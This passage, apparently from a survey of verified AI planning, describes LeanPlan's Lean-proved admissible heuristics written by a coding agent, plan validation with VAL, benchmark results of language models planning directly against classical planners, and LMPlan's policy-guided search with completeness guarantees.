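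Pereira, Corrêa and colleagues (2026), in *LeanPlan*, apply the Lean approach to this problem. GPT-5.6 Sol, working as a coding agent, writes a heuristic for each domain and proves two properties for all reachable states:

- h(s) = 0 in every goal state;
- h(s) ≤ 1 + h(s′) for every step from s to s′.

The second property means that no action lowers h by more than one. If a plan with k steps leads from s to the goal, h falls from h(s) to zero in k steps, so h(s) is at most k.

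In Miconic, the heuristic is 2w + r + f, where w is the number of passengers waiting, r the number riding, and f the number of other floors that the lift still has to visit. Suppose the lift is on floor 1 and two passengers on floor 3 want to go to floor 5. Then w = 2, r = 0 and f = 2, so the heuristic's value is 6. The shortest plan also has six steps: two lift moves, two boardings and two exits.

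The agent produced an admissible heuristic with an accepted proof in all 13 domains, including Transport. This is probably partly because each of the two properties concerns a single state or step, whereas the correctness of a general plan concerns a whole run. The agent also had more resources, with an average of 70 minutes and $17.30 per domain.

Proving a heuristic admissible does not show that it is useful, since a heuristic that always returns zero is also admissible but gives the search no guidance. The agent therefore had to beat the planner Scorpion on the training instances. On 1,170 test instances, with five minutes for each, LeanPlan solved 348 and Scorpion 272. Pereira and colleagues guarantee that any plan LeanPlan returns is a shortest one, but it did not find one in time for most of the instances. In the Spanner domain it solved only 72 of 90 instances, although a correct general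 plan exists for that domain, because finding a shortest plan is harder than finding some plan.

The method also treats the class of instances differently, because the agent chooses which assumptions its proof needs and writes a check for them. The check must accept all the training instances. LeanPlan runs it before each search and does not use the heuristic if the instance fails. Only three of the test instances failed. During development, the checks exposed an error in an official competition file, where a tile was both clear and occupied by a robot. The guarantee still depends on the correctness of Lean's kernel, compiler and runtime, the program that reads PDDL files, and the Lean definitions of PDDL's semantics.

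### Checking each plan before using it

A simpler way to avoid wrong plans is to simulate each plan with a validator like VAL before executing it, whatever method produced it. The check requires only the action schemas, the initial state and the goal, not a description of a class or a proof about the program. It also removes the danger of dead ends. If a plan for Spanner makes the man walk past a spanner he needs, this happens only in the simulation, and another method can still start from the real initial state.

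A language model can also plan each instance directly, with a validator checking the result. Early models were very bad at this, but Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025) found in *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* that newer models were much better. They generated 45 new instances in each of eight competition domains, some with hundreds of blocks, and checked every plan with VAL. GPT-3.5 solved none of the 360 instances and GPT-5 solved 205. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 245, more than the best classical planner in the comparison, which solved 234. With all names replaced by random strings, Gemini 3.1 Pro still solved 231.

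The totals hide large differences between domains. The last column shows where Stein and colleagues obtained a general plan with a correctness proof:

| Domain | Gemini 3.1 Pro, of 45 | Best classical planner, of 45 | General plan with a Lean proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld | 34 | 29 | yes |
| Childsnack | 44 | 31 | not attempted |
| Floortile | 25 | 21 | not attempted |
| Miconic | 36 | 45 | yes, for a version with several buildings |
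| Rovers | 16 | 34 | yes |
| Sokoban | 15 | 22 | not attempted |
| Spanner | 45 | 38 | yes |
| Transport | 30 | 33 | no proof found |

Validation ensures that all 245 plans are correct and would have detected any wrong plan among the rest, but it could not produce the missing plans. In Rovers, Gemini 3.1 Pro failed on 29 of 45 instances. The Lean program solves every Rovers instance, however large, that meets its conditions, which people based on material from the same competition. Newer models will probably solve more instances directly, but each new instance will still require a new attempt, which may fail and takes far more computation than running a finished program.

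A planning system can guarantee valid plans by construction instead of checking them afterwards. *Language Models For Generalised PDDL Planning* (Chen, Zenn and colleagues, 2025) presents LMPlan, a system in which a language model writes a policy for choosing among the applicable actions in each state. If the policy picks an inapplicable action, the system substitutes a random applicable one. The system returns a plan only when it has reached the goal, so every plan it returns is valid, but the policy can run forever without reaching the goal.

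To rule this out, Chen and colleagues also combine the policy with a search that alternates between two lists of states to explore, one with every state it has found and one with the states that the policy recommends. The search follows a good policy to the goal, but even with a bad policy, the first list ensures that it eventually visits every reachable state and so finds a plan whenever one exists. This guarantee holds for any policy and needs no proof about the domain, but it assumes unlimited time and memory. Even ten blocks have millions of reachable arrangements, so on an instance with hundreds of blocks the search is useful only if the policy or the heuristic guides it well.
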